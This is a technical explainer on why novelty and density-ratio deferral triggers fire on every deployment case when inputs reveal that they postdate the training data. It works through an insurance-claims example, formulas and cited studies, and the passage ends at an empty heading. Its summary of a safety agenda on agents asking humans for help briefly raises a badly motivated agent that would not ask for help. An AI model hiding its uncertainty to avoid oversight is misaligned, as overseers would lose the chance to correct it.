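# Deferral rules that break when deployment inputs are always newer than training data

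## What is a deferral rule, and how does time enter its inputs?

A deferral rule determines, for each case, whether a machine-learning model acts on its own output or a human makes the decision. In online content moderation, for example, an algorithm filters out what is easy to recognise as inappropriate, and human moderators screen the rest. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives this example and one from medicine, where a model could sort chest X-rays and leave some of them to a radiologist. Some deferral rules give a human any case that looks unlike the model's training data. But every case a model handles in deployment is newer than all of its training data, and if the inputs reflect that difference in time, every case can look unfamiliar.

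Suppose an insurer uses a model to approve claims, refuse them or pass them to a human reviewer. The model's training data cover three years, days 1 to 1,095, and it starts work on day 1,096. Each day 1,000 claims arrive and the reviewers have time for 50, so the model must settle at least 950 itself. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) calls the share that a model settles itself its coverage, which here cannot fall below 95%.

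The rule's usefulness then depends on which 50 claims it sends to the reviewers. Suppose the model would get 40 of the day's 1,000 claims wrong. A perfect rule sends the reviewers all 40, with ten places to spare. Choosing 50 claims at random catches two of the errors on average and uses the other 48 places on false alarms, which are claims the model would have settled correctly. The false alarm rate is the share of the claims the model would have got right that go to the reviewers, here 48 of 960, or 5%. A rule that hands over every claim has a false alarm rate of 100% and doesn't show the reviewers which claims are more likely to be wrong.

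### Rules that compare chances of error

Chow gave the classic answer in 1970. Charge 1 for a wrong answer, nothing for a right one, and a fixed cost c for abstaining. A model that picks the most probable answer y for an input x is wrong with probability 1 − max_y P(y | x), so abstaining is the cheaper course once that probability exceeds c. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule in this form, with ties going to abstention:

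abstain if max_y P(y | x) ≤ 1 − c

If a wrong decision costs the insurer €500 and a review costs €100, then c = 0.2. The model approves a claim when the probability that it is valid is above 0.8, refuses it when that probability is below 0.2, and sends everything in between to review. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same value of c to show that the rule doesn't require exact probabilities. The decision is the same whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96, so the model only has to place each case on the correct side of each threshold.

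Chow's rule treats the human as a flat price. Reviewers make mistakes too, and more of them on some claims than on others. Mozannar and Sontag therefore put the expert's own errors into the sum. Write h(x) for the model's answer, m for the expert's, and r(x) = 1 for a handover. The loss of the whole system is

L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. On each input exactly one of the two terms counts, and the loss is smallest if the party more likely to be right takes the case:

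hand over if max_y P(y | x) ≤ P(m = y | x)

This is the learning-to-defer rule. It can keep a claim on which the model is 70% sure if reviewers get such claims right 65% of the time. It can also defer a claim on which the model is 90% sure if a reviewer who can telephone the claimant would be right 95% of the time. When reviewers' time is scarce, it helps to require a margin before deferring. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) gives this version of the rule for a model that is already trained, deferring a case when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than a set threshold. The insurer could raise that threshold until only 50 claims a day exceed it.

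Time already enters the deferral rule through the human expert, whose performance can change during the day. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) cite a mammography study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. The best rule then depends on the hour as well as the case. Mou and colleagues hold the task constant and let only the expert change.

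Nobody knows P(y | x) exactly, so engineers usually use the model's score for its top answer instead. They set the threshold on held-out data. The insurer scores a set of old claims and sets the threshold so that the least confident 5% fall below it. This threshold defers 50 claims a day only while the scores of new claims have the same distribution as the old ones.

### Triggers that look for unfamiliar inputs

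*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to distrust a prediction. The case may be ambiguous, either because the input doesn't determine the answer or because the model has learned the wrong relationship for inputs like it. Or the case may be too unlike anything in the training data. A novelty trigger is a deferral rule for this second kind of case. It computes a score s(x) for how much x differs from a reference set, usually the training data, and defers when s(x) exceeds a threshold. Engineers have built such scores from density estimates, from classifiers that draw a boundary around the training data, and from networks that learn to reconstruct familiar inputs and reconstruct unfamiliar ones poorly. Ruggieri and Pugnana mention a medical system whose novelty trigger withholds predictions for patients younger than those in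 its training data.

The formula for s(x) includes neither the right answer nor the model's error. An unfamiliar case can be easy, such as a cracked windscreen on a car that went on sale last month, while a hard case, such as a whiplash claim with two contradictory medical reports, may have thousands of similar examples in the training data. Hendrickx and colleagues consider the trigger's independence from the model convenient, because the same trigger can be placed in front of any model, but also its main weakness, because the trigger cannot learn from the model's mistakes.

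Most classifiers learn only the relation between inputs and answers, not how common an input is. They still return a score for inputs far from the training data, and that score can be high. When it is, Chow's rule accepts the classifier's answer instead of deferring.

Safety researchers have emphasized this. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) described asking humans for information as a natural approach when a system detects an input from outside its training distribution, but conceded that it may be unclear what to ask and that there may be no time to ask in urgent situations. The fullest recent case is Plaut's 2026 research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*. Plaut reasons that developers would presumably not have deployed a system that behaved badly in training, so a likely cause of bad behavior in deployment is some difference between the two settings. Plaut grants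 exceptions, such as faults too rare for testing to catch and faults the developers knew of and accepted.

Plaut thinks broader training helps but cannot ensure that nothing in deployment is new, because no one can cover every scenario in a general environment and because the world keeps changing, so an agent may meet a situation that was not possible when it was trained. People who build robots agree that training cannot cover every scenario. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), an earlier paper from Plaut's group, gives the examples of mechanical wear, interfering humans and materials that a robot's limbs cannot handle. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) concludes that no training pipeline will cover every situation.

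A system cannot always learn to generalise correctly instead of deferring, because its training data may not determine which action is correct. Plaut gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered worktop and, in deployment, finds a vase in the way. Breaking the vase might be bad, good or neutral, and the training data fit all three. More intelligence does not help the robot, because the data lack the fact it needs about what people want.

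The remaining option is supervision, but Plaut argues that constant supervision fails because deployed systems will outnumber people and a human may respond too slowly to check each action before the agent takes it. A second AI system could do the checking, but it may misgeneralise as well. Plaut proposes that agents should recognise when they are uncertain or in an unfamiliar situation, ask for help, and do something safe until help arrives. One person could then supervise many agents. One objection is that even this may overwhelm the supervisors. Plaut replies that if people cannot at least partly supervise agents, nobody should deploy them in high-stakes work. Another objection is that a badly motivated agent would not ask for help. Plaut replies that the method belongs in the training that shapes an agent's motives and was never meant to catch an agent that is already hostile.

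The argument for asking seems sound, but it assumes a changing world. If the distribution has always shifted by the time an agent is in use, then "ask when the distribution has shifted" means "always ask". Plaut's proposal works only if unfamiliarity comes in degrees, and its accompanying theorems do assume a distance between situations. The insurer likewise needs a measure that separates today's 50 strange claims from the other 950.

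### Density ratio, support and kinds of shift

The standard measure of unfamiliarity is the density ratio,

w(x) = p_deploy(x) / p_train(x)

or how much more probable an input is in deployment than it was in training. If hail claims made up 2% of the training data and make up 6% of what arrives now, and they otherwise look the same as before, each of them has a density ratio of 3. Statisticians introduced the ratio for a different purpose. Counting every old hail claim three times turns the model's average error on old data into an estimate of its error on new data. A novelty trigger uses the same number as an alarm and hands over when w(x) is high.

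The ratio can be arbitrarily large. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and deployment inputs have density −log(x). The ratio grows without limit as x approaches 0, even though training inputs can land arbitrarily close to 0. The problem is worse when a deployment input lies outside the support of the training distribution, meaning the set of inputs to which that distribution gives any probability. If the insurer never sold boat policies during the three years, a boat claim is such an input. The denominator is then zero, and the ratio is infinite by convention.

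Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for a given input stays the same. For example, a stormy spring brings more hail claims, but the right decision on each claim is the same as it would have been last year. Under concept drift, the right answer for a given input changes. If a court strikes down the insurer's flood exclusion, a claim that was rightly refused in March should be approved in April. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) and *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution of inputs and answers, and call the narrower kind actual or real drift. From here on, this report uses "concept drift" only in the narrower sense.

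No measure of the inputs alone can detect pure concept drift, because April's flood claims look just like March's. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) tested this on artificial streams of 20,000 cases with a change halfway through. A detector that learns to distinguish old inputs from new ones found a covariate shift within 1,000 cases but missed every concept change.

What the insurer cares about is the error rate, and that calls for another distinction. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, call a shift harmful if it raises the model's expected loss by more than a tolerance fixed in advance:

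R_deploy > R_train + ε

Any other shift is benign. Suppose the error rate was 4% in training and the tolerance is one percentage point. If a new phone app changes the layout of claims and the error rate rises to 4.5%, the shift is benign. If a wave of battery fires pushes it to 7%, the shift is harmful. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that alarms should respond only to harmful shifts, whatever their type. In one of their examples, the share of one class falls from 70% to 30%, but a model that separated the two classes well before the shift still does. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies the same test to the loss averaged over all the time since deployment, so one bad day won't necessarily trigger an alarm.

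These definitions describe a whole stream of cases, but a deferral rule has to judge each case separately. The battery fires make the stream harmful, even though most of the day's claims are as easy as before. A stream that is benign on average can also contain a few claims that the model gets badly wrong.

### How an input gives away its date

Temporal shift is any difference between training and deployment data that arises over time. It can involve covariate shift, concept drift or both. A trigger can respond to it only through information in the input that reveals when the case was produced, which may be called time markers.

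| Kind of time marker | Example in a claim |
|---|---|
| Date or counter | the filing date; a claim number that only goes up |
| Software or form version | a field that the old form lacked |
| Trending quantity | an hourly repair rate higher than in any earlier year |
| New product or word | a scooter model launched this spring |
| Person | a letter that names a newly appointed official |
| Event | "the storm on last week's news" |

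The lower rows matter most for text because they remain when someone deletes the date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) uses 29 phrases tied to particular years, including a mention of the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, which indicates 2026 without stating the year. People's names are also strong clues, according to *Towards Effective Time-Aware Language Representation* (2024), while places and organisations are more stable over time. The same paper distinguishes the time a document was written from the time it is about. For example, a claim filed on day 1,200 may be about damage on day 900.

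*Dating Texts without Explicit Temporal Cues* (Kumar and Lease, 2012) shows how much information simple word statistics can extract from such clues. Its best model estimated the midpoint of a person's life from their Wikipedia biography with a median error of 22 years, over a range that began in 3800 BC. That error is far too large for dating an insurance claim. But a novelty trigger only has to determine whether a claim comes from before or after day 1,095, which is easier, and it can combine many weak markers.

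Other systems have different markers that an input is new. For software agents, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists tools whose interfaces change and stored memories that go out of date. A language model has a training cutoff, the date its training data end, and any mention of a later event marks a user's question as new.

The date field is the clearest sign that a claim is newer than the training data. No training claim has a day number above 1,095, so every claim from day 1,096 onwards lies outside the support of the training data, and its density ratio is infinite regardless of the damage.

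## Why does a novelty or density-ratio trigger fire on every new case?

Once the date has made the ratio infinite, nothing else about the claim can change it. Write a claim as x = (t, v), where t is the day it arrived and v is the rest: the damage, the sum, the policy, the letter. If v doesn't depend on the day within either period, the density ratio splits into a factor for the date and a factor for everything else:

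w(t, v) = w(t) · w(v)

Suppose scooter claims with a whiplash injury are 40 times as common now as they were in training, so w(v) = 40, while w(v) = 0.9 for cracked windscreens. A trigger could rank these claims by w(v) alone. But w(t) = ∞ for every new claim, so the product w(t)w(v) is infinite for both and the trigger can't rank them.

Training and deployment now have disjoint supports, so no input is possible under both. The density ratio is 0 for every old claim the insurer has received and infinite for every new one. All 1,000 claims on day 1,096 therefore exceed any threshold, however high, and are deferred, so the 50 that reviewers read are chosen by chance.

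Strictly speaking, the density ratio is undefined when every deployment input is newer than the training data. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (Xu, Yu and Huang, 2025) defines it only where the deployment support lies inside the training support. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the same problem in fields from chemistry to climate science and separates missing coverage from thin overlap, where the ratio exists but is hard to estimate. More data can fix thin overlap but not missing coverage, since another million claims from the same three years would include none from day 1,096. The survey also shows that agents are more exposed than classifiers, because the ratio for a sequence of steps is the product of the ratios for each step, so one step that was impossible in training leaves the whole sequence without a ratio. For an agent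 that makes 200 tool calls, a single reply with a version number from after its training is enough to cause this.

The theory of abstention reaches the same dead end. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, bound how often a rule rejects new cases:

rejection rate in deployment ≤ rejection rate in training + TV

TV is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for disjoint ones. At 1, the bound allows the rule to reject everything, and the paper calls the bound "vacuous". One of the paper's two algorithms, which uses no labels, rejects everything if it can use the date. It looks for two classifiers that agree on the training cases but disagree on many new ones, and it rejects the cases they disagree about. For example, one classifier could answer "yes" to every claim, while the other answers "yes" up to day 1,095 and "no" afterwards.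 They would agree on every old claim and disagree on every new one.

*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) gives an algorithm whose expected loss is at most the cost of abstaining times the total variation distance between training and deployment inputs, plus a term that shrinks as the training data grow. With disjoint supports that distance is 1, so at a review cost of €100 the guarantee is €100 a claim, or €100,000 a day, which is the cost of reviewing everything. Letting the model settle every claim would lead to 40 errors a day at €500 each, or €20,000. The guarantee is weak because it has to hold for any new distribution, including one that consists entirely of the model's mistakes.

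A rule that also considers the model's confidence might seem safer. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derived the best rule for a system that should reject both hard cases and foreign ones. With a as the charge for rejecting a familiar case and b as the charge for keeping a foreign one, it is

hand over if (1 − a − b) · (1 − max_y P(y | x)) + b · p_out(x) / p_train(x) > a

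The left side adds Chow's probability of error to a density ratio, where p_out is the distribution of the foreign cases. Where p_train(x) = 0, the rule always hands the case over, even if the model is certain and right. The mathematics is sound, but it assumes a penalty b for keeping a foreign case, whether or not the model answers it correctly. That penalty doesn't apply to the insurer, which loses nothing when a claim is settled correctly, however new the claim is.

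### What a classifier learns from the date

Engineers seldom know either density, so they estimate the ratio from samples. A common method trains a classifier to tell the two samples apart. Label the deployment inputs 1 and the training inputs 0, weight the two groups equally, and let c(x) be the classifier's probability that x comes from deployment. By Bayes' rule, as Choi, Liao and Ermon (2021), in *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation*, set out,

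w(x) = c(x) / (1 − c(x))

An input that the classifier puts at 0.75 has a ratio of 3, and one that it cannot place has a ratio of 1.

Give this classifier the insurer's claims and it needs only one question: is the day number above 1,095? A decision tree finds the split at once and reports probabilities of exactly 0 and 1. A logistic regression on the date does something odder. Its estimate of the ratio is

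ŵ(t) = exp( b · (t − 1,095.5) )

where b is the slope it has learned. Every increase in b pushes the two groups' probabilities closer to 0 and 1 and lowers the training loss, so no finite b is best. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the general fact that on separable data the loss has no finite minimiser and the weights grow without limit. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent, the usual training method, heads towards the separator with the widest margin, and very slowly.

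In practice, the estimate is finite and depends on when the engineers stopped training. For a claim from day 1,096 it is 1.6 at b = 1, about 150 at b = 10 and about 22,000 at b = 20. The other ten features may still shift the score a little from claim to claim. But if they have the same distribution in both periods, their true contribution is zero, and the classifier's ranking of the day's claims comes from sampling noise.

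Even without a date column, text can reveal roughly when it was written. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) examined tests for whether a language model saw a given text in training. Researchers had often evaluated these tests by comparing old texts with new ones, and Das and colleagues suspected that the age of the texts was enough to tell them apart. They therefore built classifiers that don't use the language model. They tried these on Wikipedia event pages, with old texts from before 2017 and new ones from after the start of 2023. A rule that only extracts the latest date in each passage recognised 52.3% of the old texts while mistaking 5% of the new ones for old. A classifier that counts words recognised 94.7% of the old texts at the same error rate on new ones.

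The separation is much weaker over shorter gaps. Das and colleagues also compared scientific papers from February and March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a formatting term tied to that month's deadline for a computer-vision conference. Yet their best word list recognised only 2.7% of the February papers at an allowed error rate of 1%. So a density-ratio trigger applied to undated text won't necessarily fail on the first day. It will give enormous scores to the few texts that mention something new and roughly ordinary scores to the rest. The share with enormous scores will grow as new words spread.

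### Bounding the ratio leaves every new case tied

Statisticians have a standard answer to ratios that explode. Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011), in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, compare the deployment distribution with a mixture of deployment and training data:

w_α(x) = p_deploy(x) / ( α · p_deploy(x) + (1 − α) · p_train(x) ) = w / (αw + 1 − α)

Here α, between 0 and 1, is the share of deployment data in the mixture. The mixture gives some probability to everything that can occur in deployment, so the denominator is never zero for a new case and the relative ratio cannot exceed 1/α. The relative ratio is also smoother than the ordinary one, and estimates of it converge faster as the samples grow. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) uses an even mixture and shows that as two normal distributions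 move apart, the ordinary ratio soon becomes very large, while the relative ratio stays between 0 and 2.

For the insurer, put p_train(x) = 0 into the formula. The term p_deploy(x) cancels and leaves

w_α(x) = 1/α

for every new claim. With an even mixture the scooter claim scores 2 and so does the windscreen. The estimate no longer swings wildly from sample to sample, but it is a stable estimate of a constant. Nor can anyone recover the lost order afterwards. Liu and colleagues convert a relative ratio back into an ordinary one with

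w = (1 − α) · w_α / (1 − α · w_α)

and at w_α = 1/α this divides by zero. They avoid that by first capping the relative ratio just below 1/α, at a level that corresponds to some chosen maximum D for the ordinary ratio. Every new claim then receives the value D.

Another repair adds noise to the data to widen the supports until they overlap. *Dequantified Diffusion-Schrödinger Bridge for Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) takes this approach, and calls a shared support smaller than some threshold a "support-chasm". In principle the noise restores the ranking, because w(t) becomes finite and w(v) counts again. But the date still dominates the ratio. If the insurer adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 30 days to every date, then two years after training the date contributes about 300 to the natural logarithm of the ratio, while the scooter claim's other features contribute 3.7. An estimator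 would have to get the date's contribution right to within about 1% for the effect of the other features to be detectable.

### Overlap alone does not make the estimates right

Suppose the supports do overlap, so that a true and finite ratio exists everywhere. Choi, Liao and Ermon use two normal distributions to show how badly the classifier method can still go wrong. Both have standard deviation 1, and their means are m and −m. Any number can occur under either, and the true ratio is

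w(x) = exp(2mx)

A logistic regression has the right form for this problem, and its slope should converge to 2m. Take m = 5 and 1,000 cases from each distribution. A case from the upper distribution falls below zero about once in 3.5 million draws, so the two samples almost certainly don't overlap. The data are then perfectly separable, as they were with the date, and the slope grows without bound instead of converging to 10. If training stops at a slope of 30, the estimated ratio at x = 0.5 is about 3.3 million, while the true ratio is 148.

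Only cases that fall on the wrong side of zero can limit the slope, and Choi and colleagues show that the sample size needed to see them grows exponentially in m². It takes about 3.5 million cases from each distribution to expect one such case at m = 5, and about a billion at m = 6.

With a single feature, this does little harm to the ranking, since exp(bx) rises with x for any positive slope. It does make a fixed threshold less reliable, because a cut-off of 1,000 falls at a different x for each slope. With several features, the direction of the slope also matters, and a handful of extreme cases determines it. In a two-feature version, with means at (0, 0) and (3, 3), the learned ratios were already visibly wrong.

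Choi and colleagues propose mapping both samples into a space where they lie closer together and estimating the density ratio there. This works because an invertible map leaves the ratio at each point unchanged. But that also means the ratio for a date that never occurred in training remains infinite after the mapping, so the method cannot help with such dates.

Training and deployment data overlap less as sequences get longer. Suppose an agent's steps are independent and each step's squared density ratio averages 1.1, where identical distributions would give 1. Chen and colleagues' formula then gives an average of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, for 50 steps and about 190 million for 200 steps. Estimates vary more from sample to sample as this average grows, so a trigger that scores whole sequences can fail even when each step looks almost the same as in training.

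*Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) warns that its estimator explodes when the two samples share little support, and suggests checking for this by plotting a histogram of the estimated ratios for each sample. If the histograms don't overlap, the samples share little support.

A very large ratio doesn't show that the model is wrong, either. In *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios*, a model fitted only to old data still had a controlled error on new data when the ratio was unbounded, as long as very high values were rare enough. In some simulations, that model did better than one corrected with the true ratio.

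### Triggers that measure distance fail later

A density ratio depends on whether old cases occur at a point, not on how far away the nearest ones are. Xu, Wang and Nguyen (2026), in *Stable Causal Estimation with Optimal Transport*, encounter this problem in American health data. Almost everyone aged 65 or over has Medicare, the public insurance for older people, so ratios between those with and without it are effectively unbounded. The paper replaces the ratio with the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, which stays finite. It is also finite for the insurer's dates. Moving the training claims to day 1,096 takes an average of 548 days per claim, and moving them to day 1,097 takes 549.

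Many novelty triggers use distances of this sort. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a case lies from the training average, in standard deviations and with allowance for correlations. Give each claim ten standardised features plus the date, and suppose for now that none of the eleven are correlated. The squared distance is then

D² = Q(v) + ((t − 548) / 316)²

where Q(v) is the sum of the ten squared features. The training days run evenly from 1 to 1,095, so their mean is 548 and their standard deviation is √((1,095² − 1)/12) ≈ 316. If the ten features are normal and haven't changed since training, Q(v) averages 10. For eleven normal quantities, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with eleven degrees of freedom, and 99% of cases fall below 24.7. The insurer sets its threshold there.

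| Day | Time since training ended | Added by the date | Average D² | Handed over, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,096 | 1 day | 3.0 | 13.0 | 17 |
| 1,349 | 8 months | 6.4 | 16.4 | 50 |
| 1,460 | 12 months | 8.3 | 18.3 | 89 |
| 1,761 | 22 months | 14.7 | 24.7 | 440 |
| 1,825 | 24 months | 16.3 | 26.3 | 590 |
| 2,120 | 34 months | 24.7 | 34.7 | 1,000 |

Eight months after training ends, the trigger fills all 50 of the reviewers' places, although only the dates of the claims have changed. The average claim reaches the threshold at about 22 months, on day 1,761. After 34 months the date alone exceeds the threshold, so even a claim with exactly average features goes to a human.

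The 22-month figure depends on the set-up. The average claim crosses the threshold after about 0.61 times the length of the training period, so with a model trained on a single year of claims, this would happen in about seven months. Extra features raise the threshold and so delay the crossing, which comes after nearly four years with 100 features instead of ten. In a trigger with thousands of features, the date might not matter for a very long time, provided it enters as only one of them.

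The distance to the nearest training case starts even more gently. On day 1,096 the newest training claim is one day away, or 0.003 standard deviations, and the date adds practically nothing. The gap then grows by the same amount every day. No training claim can be nearer than the gap in time, so a trigger with threshold τ must fire on everything once

t > 1,095 + 316τ

With τ = 2, that is 632 days, or about 21 months. Many claims cross the threshold earlier because the gap adds to their distance in the other features.

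For text, a trigger can use perplexity, the exponential of a language model's average surprise per token (a word or piece of a word), where surprise is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. A claimant's letter of 400 tokens with an average surprise of 3 has a perplexity of 20. If five ordinary tokens are replaced with new names or words that have a surprise of 12 each, the average rises by 5 × 9 / 400, or 0.11, and the perplexity rises to 22.5. With a threshold of 35, about 25 of the 400 tokens have to be new before the trigger fires. Averaging therefore keeps a few new words from firing the trigger on a long text, but it does little for short ones. In a message of 20 tokens with the same initial average, two new words raise the perplexity to 49. Perplexity also never becomes infinite as the density ratio does, because language models give every token some probability.

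### A false alarm rate set on old claims

The insurer chose 24.7 so that about 1% of claims would exceed it, and in the training period about 1% do. More careful methods have the same limit. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, turn any novelty score into a p-value by comparing the new case with a calibration set of n held-out cases:

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration cases at least as unfamiliar as x) / (n + 1)

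Handing over when p(x) ≤ 0.05 guarantees a false alarm rate of at most 5% on average, for any score and any distribution, as long as the new case is an inlier. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) defines an inlier as a case from the same distribution as the calibration data. If claims include their dates, no claim after day 1,095 is an inlier, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. With 9,999 calibration claims and a score that ranks every later date above all earlier ones, each new claim gets the smallest possible p-value, 1 in 10,000.

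Each new claim comes from a different distribution than the training data, so flagging all 1,000 produces no statistical false positives. But the insurer wanted to know which claims the model would get wrong, so it counts the flags on the 960 claims the model gets right as false alarms.

Ordinary drift can break the calibration, even without a date column. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) set novelty thresholds on training data for 96 combinations of encoders and datasets, covering images, text and documents. The thresholds should have flagged 10% of normal cases but flagged 19.4%. Thresholds set on held-out normal cases from the test data flagged 10.0%. Correcting for a shift in the features' averages did not help, because their spread had changed between training and test.

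A model can still rank cases well after its fixed threshold stops flagging the intended share of them. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports a malware detector that was trained on three months of files and then tested on each later month with its threshold fixed. The threshold was meant to flag 0.1% of harmless files, but in two of the months it flagged 0.35% and 0.62%. Over the same period, the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the detector scores a random malicious file above a random harmless one, never fell below 0.9986. The detector is a classifier rather than a novelty trigger, but its misplaced threshold is a mild form of the insurer's problem.

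### A new threshold every day

If only the cut is wrong, the insurer can move it. On day t, the Mahalanobis trigger with threshold k_t hands over a claim when

Q(v) > k_t − ((t − 548) / 316)²

The date's term is the same for every claim that arrives on a given day, so it does not change their order. If the insurer sets k_t each day so that exactly 50 claims exceed it, those are the 50 with the largest Q(v), the same ones it would have picked if the date had not been in the data. Two years after training, that threshold is about 34.6. The fixed threshold of 24.7 would have handed over 590 claims instead of 50. The date's term is rising by only about 0.026 a day at that point, so the insurer can use yesterday's threshold with almost the same result and does not have to wait until evening for the day's scores.

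Correlations complicate this only slightly. If repair prices rose steadily during training, the date's term is still the same for all of a day's claims, but Q(v) now measures the distance from the price the old trend predicts for that day. If prices then level off, ordinary claims will gradually look suspiciously cheap.

A daily threshold also works approximately for nearest neighbours. On a given day, a claim's squared distance to its nearest neighbour is at least the squared time gap since day 1,095, the last day of training, plus the squared distance, ignoring dates, to its closest match among all training claims. It is at most the squared gap plus the squared distance to its closest match from day 1,095. As the gap widens, the nearest neighbour increasingly comes from the last weeks of training, so the ranking increasingly reflects how unfamiliar a claim is relative to those weeks. A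 daily threshold helps less with perplexity, because a new date stamp raises the average surprise of a short message more than that of a long letter, so part of the ranking will reflect length.

A daily threshold on the density ratio can't separate one claim from another. All the day's claims score infinity, or 1/α in the relative version, so any threshold defers all of them or none. The insurer can rank the claims by w(v) only if it computes the ratio without the date, and other parts of a claim may still reveal the date.

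A daily quota sends 50 claims to the reviewers both on a quiet day and on the day of the battery fires, so the number of handovers no longer shows that something has changed. Balachandran proved that no method using only unlabelled cases can fully solve this problem, because normal cases that have drifted and genuine outliers that resemble the tail of the normal cases can produce exactly the same stream of inputs. If such outliers make up 5% of the stream, a rule that keeps false alarms at 10% under drift can catch at most 69% of them. To do better, the insurer has to learn the right answers to some of the new claims.

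## Is it enough to remove the dates?

Reviewers' time is expensive, so before having them label new claims, the insurer will probably try deleting the date and computing the density ratio from the rest of the claim. To check whether that works, it can retrain the old-versus-new classifier without the date column and measure its area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the chance that it scores a random new claim above a random old one. The AUC is 0.5 if the classifier can't tell old claims from new ones and 1 if it separates them perfectly.

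Deleting the column that distinguishes training data from test data is sometimes enough. Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, has a dataset of house prices in which every test house has an ID of 1,461 or higher and every training house has a lower one. A classifier separates the two groups almost perfectly with the ID column and hardly at all without it (an AUC of about 0.51), because the ID was the only real difference between them.

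The data from Sberbank's Kaggle competition on Russian housing prices contain an id and a timestamp that both keep rising from the training data into the test data. Without these two columns, a classifier still separated training sales from test sales at an AUC of about 0.993.

No single column has to give the date away for this to happen. Suppose the insurer has k independent, normally distributed columns, and each has moved by δ standard deviations since training. The best possible classifier then has

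AUC = Φ( δ · √(k / 2) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. If each column has moved by half a standard deviation, one column alone gives an AUC of 0.64, ten give 0.87 and fifty give 0.994. Dropping ten of the fifty only brings the AUC down to 0.987. To get it below 0.6 the insurer would have to drop all fifty. With all fifty in place, the median new claim has a density ratio of about 500, although nothing about it would strike a reviewer as odd.

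### Dropping every column that separates old from new

Uber automated the search for such columns. *Adversarial Validation Approach to Concept Drift Problem in User Targeting Automation Systems* (Pan, Pham and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that chooses which users should get a promotion or a message. Before training the model that chooses users, the system trains a classifier to tell old user records from new ones. As long as the classifier's AUC is above a set threshold, the system removes the columns that contributed most to its success and retrains the classifier on the rest. Once the AUC falls below the threshold, the system trains the targeting model on the remaining columns.

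Pan and colleagues tested this on four snapshots of riders in the Asia-Pacific region, taken between November 2019 and February 2020. They trained on the first and tested on the other three. The old-versus-new classifier separated the first two snapshots perfectly. The best version of the procedure cut the data from 309 columns to 281, and the targeting model's average AUC on the later snapshots rose from 62.0% to 64.2%. This AUC measures how well the model ranks users who respond above users who don't. Only seven of the 309 columns held dates or times, so at least 21 of the 28 columns the procedure removed revealed the period in some other way.

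The gain was modest and depended on the type of classifier that chose the columns. Two other types raised the average only to about 62.4%. Pan and colleagues also tried seven public datasets from a competition on changing data, and in six of them a classifier could tell old cases from new ones with an AUC of 98% or more. Removing columns usually helped there too, but on one dataset a version of the procedure cut the model's AUC from 64.1% to 52.4%, barely better than guessing, presumably because it removed columns that the model needed. On all six datasets, keeping every column and weighting old cases by the estimated density ratio did worse than no correction.

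Uber wanted a better model, whereas the insurer wants a better trigger, which doesn't have to use the same columns as the model. The insurer can leave the date out of the trigger's inputs and still give it to the model. Some models rely on the date. *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025) describes "adaptive" methods, which use the timestamp as an input so that the model can behave differently at different times.

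A trigger also works only if new claims differ somewhat from old ones. If the insurer removed columns until the AUC reached exactly 0.5, every claim would have a density ratio of 1, and the trigger would go from firing on every claim to firing on none. The insurer should stop slightly earlier. Suppose 50 of the day's 1,000 claims are battery fires of a kind that never occurred in training, while the other 950 look just like old claims. The 50 then have an infinite ratio and the rest have a ratio of 0.95, so the trigger can separate them as the insurer wants. The AUC is only 0.525, so Uber's procedure with a stopping threshold of 0.6 would keep the columns that identify battery fires, provided those columns don't also reveal the date.

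The procedure works less well for changes that affect most claims. If garages begin to inflate their bills and repair prices rise generally, the repair price separates old claims from new nearly as well as a date does, so the procedure removes it too. It ranks columns by how well they separate the periods, regardless of whether the change makes the model wrong.

### Text that still shows its period

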